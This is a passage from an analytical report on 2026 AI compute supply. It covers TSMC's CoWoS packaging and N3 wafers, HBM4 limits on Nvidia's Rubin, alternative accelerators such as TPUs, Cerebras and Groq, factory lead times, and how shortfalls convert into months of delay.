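| CoWoS capacity, end of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 wafers a month | Analysts' estimates used by Epoch AI |
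| CoWoS capacity, 2026 | Over 106,000 wafers a month | Industry estimate |
| CoWoS capacity, 2027 | 227,000 wafers a month | Reported target, unconfirmed |
| Time to test a chip, compared with the H100's generation | Blackwell 3–4 times, Rubin up to 7 times | Supply-chain report, unconfirmed |
| Delivery time for new machines | Up to 8 months, from 3–6 months before | Supply-chain report, unconfirmed |
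| TSMC's expected need for machines by July 2026 | 1.9 times its original estimate | Public statement by a TSMC executive |

The estimates for 2026 agree well, though they may come from the same contacts. The only figure for 2027 is a target that would more than double capacity in a year. If capacity rises in a straight line between the year-end figures, TSMC would process about 1 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and about 2 million in 2027.

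Longer tests can cancel out some of that growth. If a Rubin chip takes twice as long to test as a Blackwell chip, a company that switches to Rubin needs twice as many testing machines for the same number of chips. Testing then adds a fourth quotient to the rule, machine hours available divided by machine hours per chip. Testing machines take up to eight months to deliver, so a company that orders too few cannot quickly correct the mistake.

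TSMC is also turning to other companies for help. GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, has agreed to make interposers for CoWoS under a five-year contract worth $2 billion. It expects to increase production in the first half of 2028, too late to ease the shortages of 2026 and 2027.

### Nvidia's Rubin and the speed of memory

A shortage can affect the quality of a chip as well as the quantity, as it has with Nvidia's Rubin. Rubin uses HBM4, a new generation of memory. Nvidia sells the chip in racks with its Vera processors, under the name Vera Rubin.

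The industry standard for HBM4, published in April 2025, specifies up to 8 gigabits per second for each of a stack's 2,048 data connections, or pins. Eight stacks at that speed can deliver about 16.4 terabytes per second (TB/s). Nvidia first planned for less than the standard and then asked for much more. The bandwidth figures in the table come from TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, and the pin speeds are those figures divided among the pins of eight stacks.

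| Date | Rubin's stated memory bandwidth | Speed needed per pin |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.3 gigabits per second |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10.0 |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.7 |
| September 2026 | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 |

A higher speed requirement reduces the usable supply because fewer finished stacks can meet it. By January 2026, TrendForce was reporting that Nvidia wanted more than 11 gigabits per second and that all three memory makers had gone back to redesign their products. Nvidia replied that its partners were on track. In February, Samsung began shipping stacks rated at 11.7 gigabits per second. This first shipment shows that at least one supplier could reach the speed, but not how many such stacks it could make.

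AMD's MI455X gets its high bandwidth differently, with 12 stacks running at about 7.6 gigabits per second, for a total of 23.3 TB/s. AMD can therefore use memory that only meets the standard, which helps when fast memory is scarce. But each chip needs 432 gigabytes, 50% more than Rubin, which is a disadvantage when all memory is scarce.

Reports of manufacturing problems with Rubin spread in the summer of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them "not true" in Tokyo on 15 July (Hsiao, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*, 2026). He also promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). He did not address a separate rumour that a later rack design, Kyber, would slip from 2027 to 2028. In August Nvidia described Vera Rubin as "now in full production".

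Between 1 and 11 September, Nvidia lowered the memory bandwidth listed on its product page from 22 to 19.2 TB/s without announcing the change. TechRadar interprets this as a choice to deliver chips on time with slower memory. Volume shipments were about to begin, which supports that interpretation, but Nvidia has given no reason.

### Did Rubin arrive late?

Nvidia reported on 17 November that its main Rubin rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, "has shipped" and that the company's roadmap is on track. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, its first with production shipments. Nvidia called this the fastest product ramp in its history. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that racks were already running at Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Large cloud companies took about a month to bring them into use, half as long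 as for the previous generation, according to Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026).

In the same month, however, Taiwan's udn reported in *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, citing unnamed industry sources, that a shortage of HBM4 had delayed Rubin's volume shipments from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. Servers with the Blackwell-generation GB300 remained the main product.

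Both accounts can be true. Exame's *Nvidia mais que dobra receita de data centers* (2026) reports that in August finance chief Colette Kress expected Rubin to provide about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter. The result was close to 19%, so Rubin roughly met the plan Nvidia had set by then. Most data-centre revenue still came from other products, which fits the report that GB300 servers still dominated. Results up to October do not show whether the larger volumes planned for the end of the year would arrive on time.

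At the end of November, the Japanese bank Nomura cut its forecast for 2026 Rubin chip supply by 19%, from about 2.02 million to 1.63 million, as 杨 (2026) reports in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*. It expects some racks to ship in early 2027 instead. Nomura blamed the switch to a new product generation and shortages of memory and other parts, so memory may account for only some of the cut.

Nomura's rack forecast fell only slightly, from 62,000 to 60,000. Those racks would hold 4.3 million GPUs, far more than the 1.63 million Rubin chips, so most of the racks must contain Blackwell chips. Cutting 2,000 racks removes about 144,000 GPUs, while the cut in Rubin chips was about 390,000. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia fills much of the gap with Blackwell racks, which use an older type of HBM. Nomura also raised its 2027 forecast from 66,000 racks to 75,000.

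According to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, Nvidia's Kress also described "demand far exceeding supply" on the November call. Her remark doesn't show which part was short.

### Why a chip can keep its FLOP rating and do less work

Nvidia cut Rubin's memory bandwidth by 13% but left its headline speed at 50 quadrillion operations per second for 4-bit numbers. Whether users notice depends on how many operations a task performs for each byte it reads from memory. Let F be the chip's rated speed, B its memory bandwidth and I the number of operations per byte. Then

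usable speed = the smaller of F and I × B.

With 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth, Rubin could reach its rated speed on tasks with at least about 2,270 operations per byte. At 19.2 TB/s, that minimum rises to about 2,600.

Generating text usually falls far below that level. A model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training), stored at half a byte each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits in one Rubin chip. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read all 200 gigabytes, which takes 9.1 milliseconds at 22 TB/s or 10.4 milliseconds at 19.2 TB/s. The arithmetic requires about two operations per parameter and takes 0.016 milliseconds. Even if the chip produces a token for each of 100 users from a single read of the parameters, the arithmetic takes only 1.6 milliseconds.

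Each user's speed therefore falls from about 110 tokens per second to 96, although the rated FLOP are the same. Real systems must also read each user's earlier text from memory, which adds to the load. Nvidia's engineers accept that memory limits this kind of work but, according to TechRadar, argue that efficient software matters more than peak bandwidth. Better software can bring a chip closer to its limit, but it could have done the same for a chip with the higher limit.

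Slower memory affects training less because the chip uses each parameter it reads for many tokens at once. But Nvidia also cut the speed of the links between Rubin GPUs from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, which can slow training when GPUs have to wait for each other's results.

The smaller eight-GPU version of Rubin lost more. Its total memory fell from 2.3 to 2 terabytes and its memory bandwidth by 26%, while its rated speed for 4-bit training fell by only about 4%. Nvidia has not explained the change, but it may have used slower memory stacks or switched off one of the eight on each GPU.

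Rubin Ultra, a more powerful version planned for 2027, could widen the gap between rated and usable performance. Nvidia has been testing versions with much less memory because of the HBM shortage, according to *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* (Li, 2026). If Nvidia cut the memory in each chip by a third, the same supply of HBM would be enough for 50% more chips. If each chip kept its rated speed and no other part ran short, a count in H100-equivalents would also rise by 50%, but the total memory available to hold models would stay the same. A model that needs 10 terabytes would take 53 chips with 192 gigabytes each, instead of 35 chips with 288 gigabytes each.

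## Do custom and unconventional AI chips face different limits?

A company that cannot get enough Nvidia GPUs can design its own accelerator, buy one with a different kind of memory, or have its chips made and packaged outside TSMC. Any of these may help the company, but an alternative adds to the world's AI compute only if it needs less of the scarcest input or uses capacity that AI companies were not already using.

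### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need the same TSMC wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM as Nvidia's chips. Broadcom and MediaTek order TPU production from TSMC on Google's behalf. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, develops Trainium with help from outside firms. Epoch AI estimates that TPUs used about 13% of CoWoS capacity and 8% of HBM in 2025, compared with 59% and 69% for Nvidia.

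Amazon's suppliers shipped about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, and Epoch AI projects another 390,000 for the first quarter of 2026. It estimates 441,000 TPUs for the same quarter, but the 90% range is wide, from 261,000 to 628,000, because the estimate relies on Broadcom's revenue forecast. Google Cloud's chief executive says the TPU business is more than twice the size of the next-largest cloud company's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Amazon is much closer to Google in number of chips, based on Epoch AI's first-quarter estimates.

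By 2026 these programmes were also competing with Rubin for N3 wafers. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that AI products will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

Nvidia has the strongest position in the queue for TSMC's capacity. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI’s Explosive Growth* (2026) relays a Korean newspaper's report that Google cut its 2026 target for TPU production because it could not get enough CoWoS. Nvidia had reserved more than half of the CoWoS capacity through 2027. But Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*, citing The Information, reports that TSMC refused requests for extra production from both Nvidia and Broadcom.

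The supply of custom chips still grew during 2026. TrendForce reported that MediaTek had doubled its CoWoS order for 2026 TPUs from 10,000 to 20,000 wafers and might seek more than 150,000 for 2027. In a note reposted by iTiger, JPMorgan expects MediaTek to receive only 55,000 in 2027, about three times the 18,000 it expects for 2026. Chen reported that Amazon also gained N3 wafers. The 65% quarterly rise in TPU shipments suggests that Google's lower target limited its growth but didn't stop it.

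A large customer with firm orders can evidently get a bigger allocation within a year or so. When the N3 factories are full, however, another customer has to give up wafers, and Chiam and colleagues think phone makers are the most likely to do so. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 2026 N3 wafers, or about 109,000, TSMC could make roughly 1.5 million more seventh-generation TPUs or 700,000 more Rubins. That is about 14 TPUs or 6 Rubins per wafer. The Rubin figure is well below the 19 accelerators per wafer in the earlier worked example, perhaps partly because Rubin's companion processors and network chips also need N3. Each Rubin is more powerful than a TPU, so using the wafers for TPUs would not necessarily add twice as much compute.

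Phone makers have no HBM to give up, so extra memory for TPUs mostly comes at the expense of other accelerators.

Packaging gave custom chips a small advantage in mid-2025. TPUs and Trainium2 use CoWoS-S, and stocks built up while Blackwell's CoWoS-L was still scarce. The advantage may not last. JPMorgan thinks TSMC is unlikely to expand CoWoS-S and expects Google's ninth-generation TPU, due in small volumes at the end of 2027, to use N2 and CoWoS-L.

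Google still needs Nvidia's chips. AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026) reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for access to 110,000 Nvidia GPUs until it has enough capacity of its own.

TPUs can replace GPUs even in the largest training runs. Google says it trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, according to udn's *台積電成勝負手！Google與輝達的晶片戰攻防拆解*. *Google scales TPU systems to 1 million chips* (Lin, 2026) describes how Google links TPUs across several data centres and how electricity becomes the limit as the system grows. At the estimated production rate for early 2026, a million TPUs would take more than two quarters to make.

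### Chips that keep data in on-die memory

An accelerator can avoid HBM by storing the model in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the logic die among the arithmetic circuits. SRAM is extremely fast, but it takes up so much silicon that a chip can hold very little of it.

Cerebras, an American company, gets around this by making one chip from an entire wafer. Its WSE-3, made on TSMC's N5 process, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which takes up half of the chip's area. Nvidia's B300 has more than six times as much memory in a package with about one thirtieth as much logic silicon.

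Cerebras's 462 cm² chip would have about 46 defects at a rate of 0.1 per square centimetre, so the simple yield formula predicts that almost none would work. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) explains how the company tolerates these defects. It divides the wafer into 970,000 tiny cores, uses only 900,000 and routes data around the faulty ones. This makes nearly every wafer usable, but each batch needs its own masks for the upper wiring layers, which adds to the cost.

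Cerebras's WSE-3 needs neither HBM nor CoWoS, and it does not need many wafers. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems in a deal worth more than $20 billion, according to Cerebras (2026). Each WSE-3 takes up a whole wafer and draws about 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 of them. TSMC made about 19 times that many N5-family wafers in the last quarter of 2025.

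Other parts may be harder for Cerebras to get. The wafer costs about $20,000, while Xie and colleagues estimate that all the parts for a complete system cost $450,000. Much of the rest goes on custom power modules, cooling and assembly. Each system also comes with a server containing 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, and higher memory prices have already raised the estimated total from $350,000. Cerebras avoids the HBM shortage, but it still has to buy memory from an industry that has shifted much of its production to HBM.

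Groq, another American company, designed a much smaller SRAM chip, which it calls a language processing unit (LPU). Nvidia licensed the technology in December 2025 for $20 billion and now sells the chip in a rack called the Groq 3 LPX. Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre process in South Korea, according to SamMobile (2026), so it needs no TSMC wafers, CoWoS or HBM. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the LPX was in full production but did not say how many it was making.

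Each LPU holds 500 megabytes, and an LPX rack of 256 holds 128 gigabytes, less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. It would fit in two Rubin GPUs but would fill 12 Cerebras wafers or four LPX racks. Storing each user's earlier text takes more memory.

These chips trade memory capacity for speed. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* lists a memory bandwidth of 150 terabytes per second (TB/s) for each LPU, about seven times Rubin's original 22 TB/s. In a benchmark that Nvidia cites, an LPX system ran Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, at 3,400 tokens per second. At one byte per parameter, a single Rubin would need 1.6 milliseconds to read the model from memory, limiting it to about 620 tokens per second if it read the whole model for each token. A full LPX rack could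 read the same model in less than a microsecond, so other delays, such as passing data between chips, must account for most of its time.

SRAM chips therefore suit work in which a few users need answers quickly, such as AI agents that must finish one step before starting the next. Some customers will pay a great deal for speed. Xie and colleagues report that Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a version of its Opus 4.6 model advertised as 2.5 times faster. GPUs are better for serving many users cheaply because they can hold more users' text.

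Even the LPX still needs HBM to run the largest models, because it relies on Rubin GPUs to read the user's input and handle attention, the part of the model that looks back at earlier text. The LPUs handle most of the remaining calculation for each new token. A buyer who cannot get Rubins therefore cannot replace them with LPX racks alone.

### Intel's packaging and Samsung's factories

Intel's EMIB method joins dies through small silicon bridges set into the base of the package, instead of placing them all on a large interposer. Chiam and colleagues report that Google and Amazon are both adopting it to different degrees. EMIB would let them make more chips if CoWoS packaging were the scarcest input, but not if N3 wafers or HBM were, because the packages still need both.

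Evidence about the value of extra packaging is mixed. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described the CoWoS shortage as easing and said TSMC was planning packaging capacity to match its supply of N3 wafers. AI Central reported in July that CoWoS was sold out for the rest of the year. Both accounts can be true, because if TSMC builds only as much packaging as its wafers require, the packaging lines can be full even though wafer supply limits chip output.

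Changing packagers also takes time. The JPMorgan note says that Amkor and ASE, two large packaging companies, were still qualifying to package TPUs, and that progress was slow. JPMorgan therefore expected no significant TPU shipments from them in 2026.

Changing foundries takes longer because the customer has to redesign the chip for another foundry's process. Design takes a year or more and production takes about six months, so a customer that started at the end of 2026 could expect few chips before the middle of 2028, even if everything went well.

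AI Central reports that Samsung's 4-nanometre lines are also fully booked through 2027 and that Samsung has imposed quotas on some processes, with priority for existing customers. That priority favours Nvidia's Groq chip over chips from new customers. Anthropic has held early talks with Samsung about a chip on Samsung's 2-nanometre process. Tesla has gone further to protect itself by having both Samsung and TSMC prepare to make two of its chips, which means paying for some of the design work twice.

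The table compares the main alternatives. The numbers of TPUs and Trainium chips are Epoch AI's estimates, and the revenue figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*.

| Chip | Process | Main memory | Packaging | Production scale | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v7 | TSMC N3 | HBM | CoWoS-S | About 310,000 in Q1 2026 | Training and running models |
| Amazon Trainium2 and Trainium3 | TSMC N5 and N3 | HBM | CoWoS | About 390,000 in Q1 2026, mostly Trainium2 | Training and running models |
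| Cerebras WSE-3 | TSMC N5 | 44 GB of SRAM | Cerebras's own assembly, no CoWoS | Units not public; company revenue of $510 million in 2025 | Both, but OpenAI's order is for running models |
| Groq 3 LPU | Samsung 4 nm | 0.5 GB of SRAM | No HBM or CoWoS | Full production since August 2026; units not public | Running models |
| TPUs and Trainium chips with EMIB | TSMC | HBM | Intel EMIB | Not public | Training and running models |

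### What H100-equivalents miss

H100e works reasonably well for comparing TPUs with GPUs because their designs are similar. It can be badly wrong for SRAM chips, and the first problem is the speed rating. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second for the WSE-3, which would make it equal to 126 H100s. Xie and colleagues point out that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, the rating falls to 15.6 quadrillion, or about 16 H100s.

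Cerebras's newer CS-4 system, which began shipping in the third quarter of 2026, has three wafers and a rating of 750 quadrillion operations per second, according to Sacra. If Cerebras calculated this figure the same way, the system would count as about 95 H100e instead of 760.

Even a correct speed rating doesn't measure memory. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* rates the LPX rack at 315 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes it equal to about 160 H100s, or 160 H100-equivalents (H100e). But the rack has only 1% of the memory of 160 H100s and about 70 times their memory bandwidth. H100e therefore greatly overstates how large a model the rack can hold and understates how quickly it can generate text for a single user.

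The difference matters most for estimates of the largest possible training run. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the parameter and the information needed to update it. A trillion-parameter model would need about 16 terabytes, which would fit in 56 Rubin GPUs but fill 125 LPX racks. Nvidia sells the LPX only for running models. Some custom chips with HBM also have a narrow purpose. For example, IEEE ComSoc describes Meta's MTIA family as aimed mainly at running models.

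Cerebras is a partial exception because it also rents out systems for training, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But chips in a large training run have to share results, and a WSE-3 can exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with other hardware, at most about a tenth of what one Rubin GPU can. The WSE-3's H100e rating therefore probably overstates what it would add to a very large run.

Chips that only run models can still help training indirectly by freeing GPUs. Suppose a developer has 100,000 GPUs and uses 60,000 to serve customers. If LPX racks took over the work of 10,000 of those, the developer could train on 50,000 GPUs instead of 40,000, a gain of 25%. SRAM chips could also contribute directly to reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. They could generate the answers, which is the same kind of work as serving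 users, but updating the model would still require chips with much more memory.

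## How long does it take to expand supply, and how much delay does a shortage cause?

Buying chips that are already in production takes an AI company about half a year, while building a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years. The delay a shortage causes is usually much shorter than the time needed to build the missing capacity. If the world has 20% less AI compute than planned and the stock is growing by a factor of 2.25 a year, it reaches the planned level 3.3 months late. If the stock is growing by a factor of 1.25 a year, the same shortage causes a delay of one year.

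### Lead times for chips, data centres and factories

A lead time is the time between deciding to expand supply and using what was ordered. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how lead times grow as a single AI company invests more in compute.

| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About half a year |
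| About $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge factory | 4–5 years |

Some of these estimates rest on only a few cases. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 GPUs to a research cluster. A factory upgrade takes about two years because ASML's lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the factory then has to install them and raise its yield. Lead times vary most for very large data centres. The developer Crusoe aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, two years after construction began, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years.

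Estimates of how long chip factories take differ partly because they cover different stages. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on VerWey's study of 635 factory projects, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. TSMC allows two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to ramp up production, or three to five in total. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives three to five years. Epoch AI's estimate is slightly longer because it includes permits and other preparation.

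### Does each tenfold increase in compute add a year?

As investment rises through four tenfold increases, from $30 million to $300 billion, the lead time grows from almost nothing to four or five years. Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

Longer lead times slow growth by making investors wait longer for evidence about returns. Investors don't know whether much larger AI systems will pay for themselves, so they are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once. Epoch AI expects them to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait until the new models reach customers, and then decide whether to fund the next.

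Epoch AI's example is OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. At its recent growth of 2.2 times a year, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

That five-year delay is hard to reproduce from the one-year rule. An increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, or about 1.8 tenfold steps. Adding a year for each step moves the date from late 2030 to about 2032. Epoch AI says the delays accumulate, but even adding one year for the first step and two for the next gives only 2033. The projection may instead include the whole lead time of a new factory, although OpenAI already faced part of that wait in 2025.

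Epoch AI is also unsure how large the effect is. Its article puts the increase per tenfold step at a year in one place and eight months in another, and calls four months plausible. At four months, simple addition gives a delay of only about seven months for OpenAI's trillion-dollar cluster.

Companies can shorten some of the wait. Elon Musk's company xAI built Colossus, a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. This is weaker evidence about chip factories, because the chips came from existing factories. Developers can also apply for permits before they have secured funding, and better benchmarks might let investors judge returns before a model reaches customers.

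The argument applies to a company's total compute, and training runs can grow faster than that total for a while. Epoch AI thought leading developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold each year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their chips.

### TSMC's expansion in 2026

TSMC is building many factories at once, so their lead times overlap. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports nearly 20 chipmaking and packaging facilities in development, 13 of them in Taiwan. TSMC used to have only four or five new factory buildings under construction at a time, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

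TSMC's spending has risen just as sharply. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, compared with $101 billion in the previous three years combined. Goldman Sachs expects it to invest $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's need for machines has nearly doubled, and that it placed this year's orders at existing prices instead of bargaining as usual because getting the machines on time mattered more than getting a lower price.

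This spending suggests that expansion need not wait for the results of each earlier round. TSMC is committing money to several years of growth at once, based on what its customers and the cloud companies tell it about future demand. But the physical lead times remain. TSMC had finished the building for its second Arizona factory by January 2026 and brought the production date forward, yet it doesn't expect high-volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Installing the machines and preparing production will take at least 18 months.

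Focus Taiwan reports that two other new N3 factories will open in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, one in the first half of 2027 and one in the first half of 2028. TSMC also plans to start N3 production in Japan in 2028.

So far the extra money has added little capacity. The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* reports that TSMC's capacity has grown by only mid-single-digit percentages each year since 2024, while its revenue rose 35% in 2025. The capacity figure appears to cover old processes as well as new ones, so advanced capacity probably grew faster.

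AI compute was able to grow much faster than factory capacity because AI companies took a larger share of the wafers and newer chips did more work per wafer. A single company's compute can also grow faster than the total if the company buys a larger share of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that one AI company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips at any time. However, AI companies can take only a limited number of wafers from other products. If AI products use 86% of N3 output in 2027, as Chiam and colleagues forecast, AI companies will have little left to take from phone makers on that node.

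### Lithography machines and skilled workers

New factories also need lithography machines, but ASML, which makes them, said in October 2026 that it would be unable to meet all orders in 2027 or 2028 (CNA, *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*, 2026). It plans to raise its capacity by 30% in each of those years, or 69% over both, but its chief executive said this would not be enough. The first phase of a new site in Eindhoven will not be ready until 2029. Until then, ASML hopes to help by upgrading machines that customers already own and selling faster models.

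TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans. It may have ordered early enough to get its machines while other customers wait. Chipmakers now want to place orders as far ahead as 2030.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) estimates the output of one extreme-ultraviolet machine. A machine that processes 160 wafers an hour and runs 84% of the time makes about 1.18 million passes a year. Each logic wafer needs about 20 passes, so it can process around 60,000 logic wafers a year. With the yields in the earlier example, that is enough for about 1.1 million two-die accelerators.

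ASML booked sales of 17 of these machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). If all 17 were used for logic chips, they could process about a million wafers a year. That would be plenty for AI accelerators, but chipmakers also need the machines for phone chips, server processors and memory. Memory makers accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales that quarter. A shortage of lithography machines can therefore limit AI chip production by limiting the supply of memory, even when there are enough machines for logic.

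The supply of skilled workers also limits expansion, especially outside Taiwan. Mail.ru's *TSMC вложит еще $100 млрд в заводы в США*, citing a Reuters interview, reports that TSMC's finance chief said local infrastructure and the number of available construction workers physically limit growth in Arizona.

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) concludes that a shortage of skilled people makes it unlikely that manufacturing could support more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. At current growth, cumulative compute would stay far below that ceiling. If the January 2026 stock of 15 million H100e tripled every year until the end of 2034 and every chip always ran at its rated speed, the total would still be less than 10³⁴ FLOP.

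AI could in principle speed up factory construction and chipmaking, but the gains so far are mostly in calculations. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) describes a 40- to 60-fold speed-up in some of the calculations behind photomasks, but lithography machines and wafer processing did not speed up as much. It also cites an industry analysis that found 3% to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses of AI. Such a gain may not raise a factory's output if another machine limits production. TSMC (2026) put the productivity gain from AI in its factories at 1% or 2%.

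### Converting a shortfall into months

Let g be the factor by which the compute stock grows each year, and s the share of the planned stock that is missing. The actual stock is then 1 − s times the planned stock. If it continues to grow at the same rate, it reaches the planned level after d years, where

(1 − s) × gᵈ = 1.

Taking logarithms and solving for d gives

d = ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln(g).

For a 20% shortfall and growth of 2.25 times a year, the delay d is 0.223 ÷ 0.811 = 0.275 years, or 3.3 months. The table gives the delay in months for other cases.

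| Shortfall in the stock | 1.25× a year | 1.5× a year | 2.25× a year | 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 30% | 19.2 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 37.3 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 7.6 |

The same calculation can convert a delay into a shortage. If the compute stock grows by a factor of g each year and all supply arrives d years late, the stock at any date is a fraction 1 − g⁻ᵈ smaller than planned. At growth of 2.25 times a year, a six-month delay leaves the world with a third less compute than planned.

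A production shortfall has to be converted into a stock shortfall, using the earlier formula *f* × (1 − 1/*g*), before the delay can be calculated. If this year's additions are 20% below plan and the stock was due to grow to 2.25 times its starting size, the year-end stock is only 11% below plan and the delay is 1.7 months. Putting the 20% straight into the delay formula would nearly double the estimate, to 3.3 months.

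The formula also assumes that growth returns to its old rate. If the missing chips arrive later on top of normal production, the delay disappears. That could happen with the Rubin racks that Nomura moved from 2026 to early 2027, provided they don't displace other racks. But if growth slows permanently, the delay keeps getting longer. For example, if the stock grows 2 times a year instead of 2.25, it is about six months behind after three years and a year behind after six.

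### When electricity is the constraint

The smallest-input rule applies to electricity too. If chip supply is 20% below plan and the supply of powered data centres is 30% below, usable compute is 30% below plan. At growth of 2.25 times a year, that is a delay of 5.3 months, and fixing the chip shortage would not shorten it.

In January 2026, at least one large cloud company told TSMC's C.C. Wei, who had asked about electricity, that it had started planning its power supply five to six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was now the bottleneck. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* takes Wei's account as an admission that chips, not power, were in short supply. The cloud company had a reason to say so, since it wanted TSMC to build more factories. But large cloud companies later brought Nvidia's Rubin racks into use within about a month, which suggests that they had power and space ready.

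TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from April that up to half of the US data centres planned for 2026 might be delayed or cancelled. By June, builders had started work on only half of those due to open that year, according to ServerNews.

Electrical equipment and grid connections caused some of the delays. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* quotes the investor Reid Hoffman as saying that some transformers would not arrive until 2029 and that only about 5 of 16 gigawatts of announced projects were under construction. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison had talked of as many as 20 buildings in Abilene, but The Information reported that the Texas grid operator could at first supply power to only eight.

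Cancelled projects do not necessarily leave chips with nowhere to be installed, because developers announce far more data-centre capacity than they build. TechInsights counts more than 200 gigawatts of announced capacity worldwide but expects only a little over 100 gigawatts to open in the next five years. If all the capacity that opens went to AI, on top of the 29.6 gigawatts in use in late 2025, AI's power supply would grow by a factor of about 1.34 a year. For the compute stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, compute per watt would have to improve by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

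The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more optimistic forecast for the largest projects. It predicts that planned power supplies will support 10-gigawatt training runs and that energy is unlikely to stop compute from scaling before 2030. A few large companies could secure that much power while many smaller projects wait for a connection.

A delay to a new chip process can do more harm when electricity is scarce. N2's power saving of 25% to 30% would let a site with a fixed power supply run 33% to 43% more compute, if the rest of the data centre's power use per unit of compute fell by the same proportion. Without N2, the site would have to wait for a larger grid connection to get the same increase.

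TSMC checks the buildings, locations and racks of its customers' AI data centres to make sure its chips will not end up in storage, because it would lose heavily if it built too many factories. Each factory at a possible new site in Texas would cost at least $20 billion, according to The Business Times' *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, and TSMC has to commit the money years before it can sell the output. It also checks because customers' forecasts are hard to add up. Wei said in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". By October TSMC was sending specialists to inspect construction and power supplies at US sites, ServerNews reports.

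Because of these checks, a shortage of electricity can later cause a shortage of chips. If TSMC sees too many unfinished sites and postpones a factory, the wafers it would have made will be missing three to five years later, when the data centres may have all the power they need.

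## How does chip supply affect which models cross compute thresholds?

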